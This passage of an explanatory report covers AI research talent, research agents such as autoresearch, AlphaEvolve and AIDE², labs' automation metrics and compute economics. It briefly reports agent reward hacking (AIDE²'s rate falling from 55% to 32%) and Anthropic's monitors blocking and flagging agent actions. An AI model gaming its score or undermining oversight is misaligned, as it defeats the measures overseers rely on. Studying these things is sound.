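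The pair argue that the students had learned less about AI. They found no similar drop in other information-technology start-ups, so a general decline at the affected universities is a less likely explanation. They also found no sign that those universities attracted weaker doctoral students. Founding a company is only a rough indicator of research training, so the study offers only suggestive evidence about the supply of future researchers.

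Journals and conferences rely on active researchers to review each other's papers. Three years after moving to industry, AI researchers were publishing about 65% fewer papers than those who had moved between universities, and they received more than six times as many patents. By 2019, industry employed about two-thirds of AI researchers but produced only about a third of AI papers. Company researchers can still review papers, though the sources here don't include a count of how many do. But people who publish less have less reason to review, and outsiders cannot review work that a company never publishes.

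Outside evaluators need to understand how a laboratory trains its models without depending on the laboratory for their income. The best candidates often work at a laboratory, and those who own its stock have a financial interest in the result. Universities have traditionally supplied independent critics, but Schneier on Security warns that they are less able to do so as researchers leave.

### Researchers who work elsewhere

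Some experienced researchers work outside the laboratories. Nearly 30% of the professors in Gofman and Jin's count left to found start-ups, although a start-up that lacks chips may end up renting them from a laboratory's parent company or selling itself to one. Evaluators can also recruit good people. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the group hired researchers from top doctoral programmes between March and June. These hires add to the number of evaluators, but a new doctoral graduate has not run a frontier training project.

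Some academics still join companies without giving up their university posts. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that Chad Jones and Anton Korinek joined Anthropic and Alexander Imas joined Google while on leave. All three study the economic effects of AI rather than how to build it, so their moves don't show how common the arrangement is among technical researchers.

China is the biggest exception to the concentration of AI research in a few American companies. Tsinghua University still helps to build notable models, and Chinese researchers write many of the most-cited AI papers. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI reports that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. More of the world's future senior researchers may therefore build their careers elsewhere. None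 of these studies gives the seniority or pay of staff at China's state-backed institutes, so it is impossible to compare their experience with that of staff at the American laboratories.

### What is known about the laboratories' own staff

Epoch AI keeps the most useful public records. Its company database includes staff numbers, revenue, funding and compute, and since 2026 Epoch has also published a daily archive of Anthropic and OpenAI job postings.

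Total staff numbers are a poor guide to research strength because they include salespeople, lawyers and other non-research staff. Job advertisements are a better guide to experience because they often require a doctorate or a certain number of years of work. But one advertisement can lead to several hires or none, and companies often approach the most sought-after researchers directly. The archive of advertisements can therefore show what kinds of people a laboratory is looking for, but not how experienced its current staff are.

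### Whether seniority matters more when agents do the engineering

Many people in the field expect agents to make senior researchers more valuable. They reason that agents can write code and run experiments, but people still have to choose the questions and judge the results, which experienced researchers do better.

A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of a project on choosing questions and judging results, and the rest on engineering. If agents make the engineering five times faster, the whole project takes

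0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36

of the original time. Human judgement now takes up 0.2/0.36, or 56%, of the project instead of 20%. Even if the engineering took no time at all, the project could be only five times faster. Good judgement then limits how much research a laboratory can do, and METR has found that agents perform significantly worse on problems that need strategic judgement.

However, researchers can have good judgement without being senior. Companies have mostly hired highly cited people early in their careers, and their best-paid researchers became younger in the two decades to 2021. This suggests that companies pay more for evidence of talent than for years of work. The records predate capable agents, so the pattern may have changed since, but they are a reason to doubt that the most valuable people will simply be the oldest.

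Direct evidence would show whether experienced researchers gain more from AI agents than beginners do. METR (2026) came close to collecting such evidence when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years, but had used AI for programming for only 19 months and AI agents for seven months.

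METR wanted to separate the value of people's work from its speed. In one question, it asked how many months people would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as what they had delivered in the previous month. Speed can rise much more than value. Someone might spend a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long, and do the rest of their work at the old pace. The average speed-up for the week is then

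0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9,

even if the website adds almost nothing to the person's research.

The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The medians for three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. When METR asked about different dates, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at start-ups reported larger gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest. They may have been more careful because they knew about METR's early 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR asked how long people had been programming but did not report results by seniority, so the survey can't show whether senior researchers gain more than junior ones. Its one finding about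 experience concerns experience with AI tools, which junior researchers can also have.

The size of the gains is also doubtful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR recommends that laboratories run similar surveys with a more carefully defined central question, and prioritize managers or productivity researchers over individual staff because they may judge the gains more accurately.

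### What happens to junior posts

If one senior researcher can direct agents that do the work of several assistants, a laboratory may hire fewer assistants. The wider software industry shows signs of this. Stanford HAI reports that employment among the youngest software developers has declined since 2024, even though overall hiring in AI has grown. It also suggests that automating coding tasks has slowed the job market for new computer science graduates. Enrolment in computer science at four-year American universities fell by 11% between 2024 and 2025. LinkedIn executive Aneesh Raman argued, according to Fortune, that AI was beginning to reduce the number of entry-level positions.

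Frontier laboratories may behave differently, because they have been growing quickly and a beginner who is very good with agents may be worth more to them than to a bank or a retailer. Industry hired almost the same number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in each of the three years to 2024 (280, 278 and 288), but agents are unlikely to be the main reason hiring was flat. Most of that period came before agents were widely useful, and even in March 2025, METR's respondents put their own gain at only 1.3 times.

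Any effect on the supply of senior researchers would take years to appear. People learn to judge results partly by producing bad ones and having someone more experienced explain what went wrong. A laboratory that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately but may later run short of experienced staff and have to recruit people trained by universities or rivals. The 145 new PhDs who took academic posts in 2024 could be among those recruits if they have enough compute to learn on.

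## Which organisations build AI research agents, and which they release

Frontier laboratories, start-ups, universities and state-backed institutes all build AI research agents, and most of these agents work in the same basic way. A person sets a goal and a score that measures progress. A model proposes a change to some code, the scaffold runs the changed code as an experiment, and a rule determines from the result whether to keep the change. The model then proposes another. The builders differ mainly in which model they use and how much they release. Frontier laboratories sell coding agents but keep their strongest models for their own staff. Other builders often publish everything they have built, which is usually a scaffold that needs somebody else's model to run.

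### One loop from start to finish

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a very small example called autoresearch in March 2026. It lets an agent improve the training of a small language model on a single Nvidia chip. Three files matter:

- prepare.py prepares the training text and calculates the score. The agent must not change it.
- train.py defines the small model and trains it. The agent can change anything in its roughly 630 lines.
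- program.md contains instructions in plain English, which the human researcher writes.

The score, "validation bits per byte", measures how well the small model predicts text that it did not see in training:

bits per byte = total loss ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes of text)

The total loss is the sum of −ln *p* over every token, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower score. Because the formula divides by the number of bytes, the agent cannot lower the score just by cutting the text into fewer, longer tokens.

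The training company Data Science Dojo describes the steps of a round. The agent first reads the instructions and all of train.py, and trains the original version once to get a baseline score, say 1.00. It then chooses a change, such as a higher learning rate (how far the model adjusts its weights at each step of training), edits the file and trains the model for exactly five minutes. It reads the new score and the peak memory use from a log. If the score has fallen, say to 0.99, the agent keeps the edit and builds the next experiment on it. Otherwise, it restores the old version and tries something else.

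Each experiment takes five minutes, so the agent can run 12 an hour, or nearly a hundred in a night. Karpathy also instructs it to reject changes that bring a tiny gain but add a lot of ugly code. The human's remaining job is to improve the agent's instructions. In his announcement, quoted by Garry's List, Karpathy suggests comparing the progress that different prompts and agents make.

The fixed time limit makes experiments on one machine comparable, but it favours changes that improve results within five minutes. Some gains will also be luck, since the agent tests about a hundred ideas a night on the same text. Karpathy's results partly address both concerns. He reported that about 20 changes from a two-day run also worked on a model twice as deep, and together cut the time to train a small model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Thickstun, the Cornell computer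 scientist, told the Los Angeles Times that experiments like Karpathy's had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

Autoresearch doesn't include a model to do the research, so users hand the files to a commercial coding agent such as Claude or OpenAI's Codex. One user, writing on HackerNoon, needed only a rented H100 to run it overnight. The agent improves a small model, but that model never does any research, so the agent's own model doesn't change.

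### The main builders

The table lists systems of very different sizes, from Karpathy's few files to whole research departments.

| Organisation | Type | System | Underlying model | What it released | Who verified the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier laboratory | Internal research agents | Claude, including unreleased versions | Claude Code and some Claude models | Anthropic's own models rated the automation index; METR assessed the overall speed-up |
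| OpenAI | Frontier laboratory | "Automated research intern" | OpenAI's own models | Codex and some models; usage figures | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier laboratory | AlphaEvolve | Gemini | Paper, mathematical results, later a cloud service | Anyone can check the mathematics; Google alone measured its internal savings |
| Zhipu | Chinese developer | Agents reportedly in production use | Probably its own GLM models | GLM weights | No known outside check |
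| Andrej Karpathy | Individual | autoresearch | User's choice | All the code | Karpathy; anyone with a suitable chip can rerun it |
| Sakana AI and university partners | Start-up | AI Scientist | Several, including GPT-4o and Claude | Code and papers | Workshop reviewers; outside researchers |
| Weco AI | Start-up | AIDE² | Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash | Paper | Weco AI |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Start-up | AI that improves its own code | Not stated by its investor | Funding announcement | No known outside check |
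| University of British Columbia, Vector Institute and Sakana AI | Universities and start-up | Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Code and paper | Its developers, on public tests |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed institute | InternAgent | User's choice | Code and paper | Its developers |

Publishing an agent's code allows outsiders to test it but doesn't ensure that they will. Sakana's AI Scientist, which proposes an idea, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it, has had more outside scrutiny than most. In 2025 the company submitted three papers written by the second version to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers scored one of them high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Researchers who independently tested the first version found that coding errors had caused 42% of its experiments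 to fail, and that it described some well-known ideas as new.

Outsiders can check some of AlphaEvolve's results without access to the system. For example, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and a mathematician can confirm this by working through the algebra. Google's claims about savings in its data centres are much harder to check because only Google has the records.

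Less is known about Zhipu and Recursive Superintelligence than about the other organisations. Zhipu, a Beijing company, publishes the weights of its GLM models, but these don't show how its agents help to build the models. Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*. GV, formerly Google Ventures, helped to lead the investment, so it has an interest in presenting the company well. GV's announcement describes a plan to teach AI to improve its own code using "open-ended" algorithms, which keep generating new problems and solutions. The announcement is evidence of investors' confidence, but it provides little evidence about whether the plan works.

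Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has built and published a complete research agent called InternAgent. It proposes and tests hypotheses on problems in a dozen scientific fields, such as predicting chemical yields. Most of its published work aims to improve methods in those fields, so it is automated research in a broad sense but only occasionally research on AI itself.

### What gets better

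*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes between systems that revise their own outputs, change their own scaffolds, train on data they have generated, or carry out AI research. Developers call all of these self-improvement. In practice, they differ in what is better at the end of the process, which may be the code that trains a model, the agent's scaffold, or the model itself.

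#### Better training code

Karpathy's autoresearch improves training code, as does Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve in some of its uses. In AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, Gemini models write many versions of a program, an automatic test scores them, and the models use the best ones to write the next generation. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs instead of the single current version that autoresearch keeps, so an approach that looks mediocre now can still lead to something good later.

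Google DeepMind used it to speed up an operation in Gemini's own training by 23%, which shortened training as a whole by 1%. The two figures fit together if the operation took up about 5% of the training time:

0.05 × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.01

This is recursive in a weak sense, since Gemini helped make Gemini's training cheaper. Saving 1% on a very large training run is worth a lot of money, but it will not make the next model much more capable. The result mattered more because of the kind of work AlphaEvolve did. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* points out that designing algorithms had seemed one of the safer human jobs in AI research until AlphaEvolve began doing it. The article contrasts this with jobs such as negotiating for a collection of undigitised papers, which may be much harder to automate.

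#### A better scaffold

An agent's scaffold is also code, so an agent can edit it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, released in May 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Its name refers to a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the new version will be better. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests each new version on a set of programming tasks. It keeps earlier versions, including weaker ones, in an archive as possible starting points. In one run, its score on a standard programming benchmark rose from 20% to 50%.

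The method assumes that an agent that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at rewriting itself. This is plausible, but the two skills are not identical. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two lines of later work. One chooses which old version to build on by how well its descendants performed, and the other lets the agent rewrite the routine that proposes the rewrites.

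Srikanth and colleagues work at Weco AI, a start-up. Their system, AIDE², tests agents directly on AI research tasks. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model or solving a combinatorial puzzle. In the outer loop, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the inner agent's scaffold. Every version of the inner agent gets the same budget in dollars, so none can score higher by spending more.

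The inner agent sees a public score while it works. The outer loop judges it on separate data that the inner agent never sees, and averages the results over all *T* tasks:

*g*(*a*) = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T) / *T*

Here *r*₁ is agent *a*'s private score on the first task, and so on. A rewrite replaces the current agent only if it has a higher *g*. Using separate data helps prevent a problem with loops like autoresearch, where an agent can gradually fit its changes to the one text used to score them.

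In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two more complete runs kept two and four rewrites. The original agent always tried to improve its highest-scoring solution. The final one switches between five strategies, and after every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. It also no longer sends the model its full history, which makes typical prompts between seven and about fifty times shorter.

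The final agent matched or beat the engineers' version on four outside benchmarks that were not used to choose it. On a separate set of tasks, it was also less prone to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent.

The rise in the grade is slightly harder to interpret, because one of the final agent's changes repaired a scoring script that had crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed. Weco's researchers present this as a good sign, because the agent fixed the test instead of exploiting it. But a repaired test can raise the grade without making the agent better at research, so the outside benchmarks are better evidence. Another addition, a rule for avoiding lucky scores, never changed which solution the agent chose on those benchmarks, and the researchers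 can't say which of the other changes caused the gains.

Whether AIDE² is fully recursive is also debatable, because the engineers' agent, not the improved one, did the rewriting throughout the main run. Weco therefore ran what it calls an ignition test, in which a discovered agent took over the outer loop. In three runs of 50 steps each, it reached an average grade of 0.780, while the engineers' agent reached 0.782 from the same starting point. The researchers call the result inconclusive and consider a decisive test too expensive. AIDE² did produce a better research agent, but nobody has shown that this agent is better at producing the next one.

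#### A better successor model

Frontier laboratories can use research agents to help train their next model, then run the agents on that model. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped build itself, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger said that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was already happening.

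Anthropic says its staff wrote all their code themselves until 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that edited whole files. It says its newest agents work with more autonomy. People at both companies still choose what to train and decide when to release it. The improvement loop therefore involves a large organisation as well as the agents, and it is difficult to tell how much of a model's improvement is due to the agents. The two companies have tried to measure this in different ways.

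### Anthropic's automation index

Epoch AI divides the research of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch based the list on published literature and brainstorming, and presents it as a first attempt. Anthropic uses Epoch's rating scale, and OpenAI uses its categories.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels in Anthropic's version. At level 0 AI plays no part, and at level 5 it works with no human involvement. At level 3, "collaborates", it does large parts of a task under close human direction. Level 4 is "leads", at which a person only supervises. Anthropic worked out the shares from Slack messages and other internal records:

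- The share of work that Claude led, 26% in August 2026, had been below 1% in February.
- More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so well over half of all the work was at the level where people still direct Claude closely.
- None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

The change in six months is too large to dismiss easily, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A model could overrate a task because the written record makes it look more complete than it was, or because AI wrote the record. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If the ratings were biased in the same way in February and August, the bias would distort each month's figure more than the change between them, provided the records and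 the rating model stayed much the same. If Anthropic's agents wrote more of the records by August, the measured change might be unreliable too.

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious cases. These figures give a better sense of supervision at this scale than the index does, because they show that a person may supervise a task without seeing most of what the agents do.

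Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to keep publishing such figures and to let outside evaluators monitor important ones. The Indian Express reports that a later assessment by METR, in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and also drew on Slack polls and interviews. Staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months before. METR's earlier survey had found some clear exaggeration in answers of this kind, so the rise is more informative than the number 12.

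### OpenAI's research intern

*Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, claims that OpenAI has built a research intern, based on the company's own measurements. The term describes a level of ability, and OpenAI does not sell a product under that name. The intern can do tasks that would take a person up to a few days, but people have to define and direct them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

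OpenAI supported its announcement mostly with data on how its staff use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. A university researcher spending $600 a day would spend the average 2021 salary of an academic AI researcher, $87,000, in 145 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its customer prices.

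Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that this can sound like three extra researchers for each person. It measures running time, however. A researcher who keeps four agents going for 6.2 hours each uses

4 × 6.2 / 8 = 3.1

agent-workdays, even if three of the four produce nothing useful. OpenAI also counts managers and infrastructure staff as "researchers", and its data cover most but not all agent use.

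The figures on completed tasks bear more directly on the claim. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. The definition of an intern includes tasks several times longer. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, so they were mostly carrying out research that people had planned.

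At OpenAI, teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where questions increased to make up for the drop. This suggests that agents had become good at fixing problems with the company's research software, which slow progress in any large laboratory, but it does not show how much faster the research went.

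### Why the two measures do not compare

Anthropic's 26% is a share of work, while OpenAI's milestone is a claim about what an agent can do. A laboratory could score highly on Anthropic's index if its agents led thousands of routine jobs, each lasting an hour or less. Another laboratory could meet OpenAI's definition with an agent capable of a three-day project, but score close to zero on Anthropic's index because it rarely used the agent.

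The two announcements also describe the human role differently. In Anthropic's usage, an AI that "leads" needs only a high-level prompt and supervision. OpenAI's "under human direction" could mean the same, or it could mean the closer guidance that Anthropic would rate as level 3. The announcements are therefore not enough to conclude that either company is ahead.

The companies' figures on agent use can't be compared directly either. Anthropic reported how many agents were running at once on one platform, while OpenAI reported agents' running time relative to human labour. Converting one measure into the other would require knowing how many research staff each company has and how many hours its agents ran.

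*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes measures that several companies could report in the same form. They include the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than labour, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI undermines human oversight. The spending share looks particularly useful because accountants can check it without relying on a model to grade other models' work. It would still be a very incomplete measure of automation, since a company can buy more chips without automating anything.

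### What outsiders depend on

An outside team that builds a scaffold around Claude or Gemini can change the instructions, the memory and the way the agent searches for solutions, but not the model's weights. When Weco's system improved itself, it changed only its scaffold, not the two models from Anthropic and Google. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same limit. These teams get a better model only when a laboratory releases one.

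Organisations that depend on a laboratory's models don't always have to pay for its best one. Weco chose Gemini 3 Flash for the inner loop because, within the budget for each task, it did as well as the more expensive models the team tried, or slightly better. With good scaffolding, a cheap model can do well when the task has a clear score. This is less certain for research in which the agent has to choose a promising question.

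The laboratory also decides what the model will help with. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* reports that Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to give worse answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic gave few outsiders access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model without this restriction. An outside team using Fable 5 for frontier AI research would therefore have a weaker assistant than it would expect from the published scores. The team might struggle to tell whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because the model was designed to give worse answers.

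Laboratories also face restrictions on their own models, but they can adapt more easily than outsiders, who can switch suppliers but only among the models for sale. In August, OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

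Outside teams can avoid depending on closed models by using open-weight ones, such as Zhipu's GLM series. They then have to supply the chips, and the model is usually less capable than the best closed one. A scaffold built around Claude can often run on an open-weight model with few changes, although prompts that suit one model may work badly with another.

Laboratories can readily use what outsiders publish. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports that its improved scaffold also raised the scores of models other than the one used in the search. A laboratory can put an unreleased model inside such a scaffold and use the resulting agent to help train the next model.

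## Whether a small team with the same AI agents could keep up

Whether a university group or start-up with the same research agents as a frontier laboratory could keep up depends largely on how well research labour can take the place of chips. The agents might narrow the gap, because small teams are short of skilled labour and agents supply it cheaply. But both the agents and the experiments they design run on chips, so the organisation with the most compute may gain the most from each new agent. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that copies of an automated researcher can work in parallel for as long as there is compute to run them, and that automation could put control of AI development into fewer hands. Anthropic also says the trend it describes would lead to an AI that builds its own successor only "given enough compute".

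### Output from compute and labour

Economists have a standard formula for output that needs two inputs, called a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

R = [*a*C^*r* + (1 − *a*)L^*r*]^(1/*r*), with *s* = 1/(1 − *r*)

- R is research output.
- C is the compute available for experiments.
- L is research labour, whether people or agents do it.
- *a* is the weight of compute in the mix, between 0 and 1.
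- *s* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, an organisation that minimises its costs will use *s*% more compute per unit of labour.
- *r* is the same information as *s*, in the form that the formula needs.

When *s* is below 1, a shortage of either input limits overall progress, but when it is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

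Let the laboratory have C = 1 and L = 1, so that its output is also 1, and let *a* = 0.5. A small team has the same labour but 1% of the compute. If *s* = 0.5, then *r* = −1 and the team produces

R = 1/(0.5/0.01 + 0.5) = 1/50.5 ≈ 0.02,

or about 2% of the laboratory's output. If *s* = 2, then *r* = 0.5 and it produces

R = (0.5 × √0.01 + 0.5)² = 0.55² ≈ 0.30,

or about 30%. One per cent is a generous assumption for a university, since even the whole of Isambard-AI had a smaller share than that of OpenAI's research compute.

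In these figures, the team has as much labour as the laboratory, which is unrealistic once agents do much of the work. If agents supply half of the laboratory's labour, and the team has as many people but can run only 1% as many agents, the team has 50.5% of the laboratory's labour. If agents supply all the labour, the team has 1% of both inputs and so produces 1% of the output, whatever *s* is.

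| Case | Output if *s* = 0.5 | Output if *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small team: 1% of the compute, same labour | 2% | 30% |
| Small team: 1% of the compute, agents do half the laboratory's labour | 2% | 16% |
| Small team: 1% of the compute, agents do all the labour | 1% | 1% |
| Laboratory: same compute, 100 times the labour | 2 times | 30 times |

Easy substitution therefore helps a small team only to the extent that people do its research or somebody else pays for its agents. It helps a laboratory with plenty of chips much more, because the laboratory can use them to run more agents.

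A gap in effort may overstate the gap in progress, because large research groups duplicate some of their own work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this by raising research output to a power, λ, which can be below 1. If λ were 0.5, a team with 30% of the laboratory's output would progress at 55% of the laboratory's speed, and a team with 2% would progress at 14%. The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the model cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would slow research.

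### What laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *s* from the choices that laboratories had made. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that time. If labour and compute are good substitutes, laboratories should have responded by buying a lot more compute per employee. The equation is

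ln(C/L) = *s* × ln(wage/price of compute) + a constant,

so *s* is the slope of a line through the data. The estimate was 2.58, which means easy substitution. In the worked example, it would give the small team about 35% of the laboratory's output.

They then measured compute as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, because researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Frontier models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, even though chips became cheaper. Laboratories still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if they had no good alternative. This gave an *s* of −0.10. Theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, and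 the small team would produce 1% of the laboratory's output.

Neither estimate is strong. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and some wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. An error in that ratio would matter little if it were constant, but would distort both estimates if it changed over time. This assumption is an especially serious problem for the version with frontier experiments, because it fixes the number of experiments in advance. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

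The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the estimate fell to 0.89, which is slightly below the dividing line of 1 but within the margin of error. At 0.89, the small team would get about 7%. The frontier-experiment estimate stayed near or below zero in all their checks, but the fixed ratio affects those checks too.

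*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine economists including Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests that laboratories randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Answers from a few laboratories would probably be better evidence about *s* than another analysis of old budgets.

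### Improvements that need a large training run

Some ideas help much more in a large model than in a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by retraining small language models with older and newer methods. They measured each method's "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so a method with a gain of 2 needs half the compute.

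An earlier study estimated that better methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The MIT-led team could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Most of the individual changes it tested less than doubled efficiency, and together they produced a smaller gain than their separate results implied.

The transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew with scale. Its gain over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a gain of about 350-fold. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from all methods at about 3,360-fold at that scale. The switch to the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data, both of which matter more in larger models, account for 88% of that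 total, counted in orders of magnitude. A developer with tiny computing budgets might have gained only about 20-fold in the same decade, less than it gained from better hardware.

Small experiments also misled researchers about how to divide compute between model size and data. Developers who followed a widely used rule published in 2020 put too much of any extra compute into larger models and too little into more data. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original experiments. At that scale, models trained by the 2020 rule and the corrected one perform about equally well, and the 2020 rule gives worse results only at larger scales. A small team that tested both could reasonably have concluded that the choice didn't matter.

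The large numbers should be treated as rough, because the models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters and the 350-fold figure is extrapolated to budgets far larger than any the team used. The experiments also included no methods from after 2023, so they leave out reasoning models and most of the recent work on reinforcement learning. But they do directly show the basic finding, that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

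Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this would mean for research agents:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. A developer with T = 1 gains nothing by raising A from 10 to 100, because its compute is the limit. A developer with T = 100 gains tenfold from the same improvement. If AI research worked like this, a small team with brilliant agents could find excellent methods but lack the compute to benefit from them.

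Researchers may have found methods that favour large models because their employers were building large models. People with little compute have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, and they could use agents to help. This would be a different line of research from the laboratories', and nobody knows how far it could go.

### Secret methods and shared ideas

A small team could also fall behind because laboratories keep their best methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used each model's training compute, release date and developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If a developer's models consistently scored higher than their compute and release date implied,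 the paper attributed the difference to that developer's own methods, data or engineering.

Among the best models, compute mattered far more than secrets. It explained 77% of the top model's performance in the first part of the period and 88% in the last. The compute used for the top model grew almost 5,000-fold, while over roughly the same time, progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5.

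Methods mattered more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, and company-specific methods and shared progress contributed about equally to the drop. Some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than the small developers used as a baseline. After allowing for differences between companies, efficiency still varied 41-fold between major developers' strong and weak models, so good in-house methods don't guarantee an efficient model.

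DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that does a lot with little compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, compared with 60 times for Microsoft, but DeepSeek's figure is too uncertain to distinguish from no advantage. The study excludes reasoning models, including R1, the model DeepSeek is best known for. It also counts "teacher models", whose outputs developers use to train smaller models, as part of a company's own technology. Some of an efficient small model's performance may therefore come from compute that someone else used to train its teacher.

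The 7.5-fold shared gain is the best evidence here that ideas spread between developers, which can happen through papers, published weights and people who change jobs. Mertens and colleagues caution that the company-specific part is large enough to make the spread slower than people often assume. Their compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, but the main result held when they left out the most doubtful of these.

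As chips and methods improve for everyone, a team with a fixed budget can eventually catch up on some measures but not on others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer that spends the same amount every year with one whose spending grows exponentially. On any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, the gap eventually closes because both developers approach the maximum. On a measure without one, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, a function that rises by the same amount each time C is squared.

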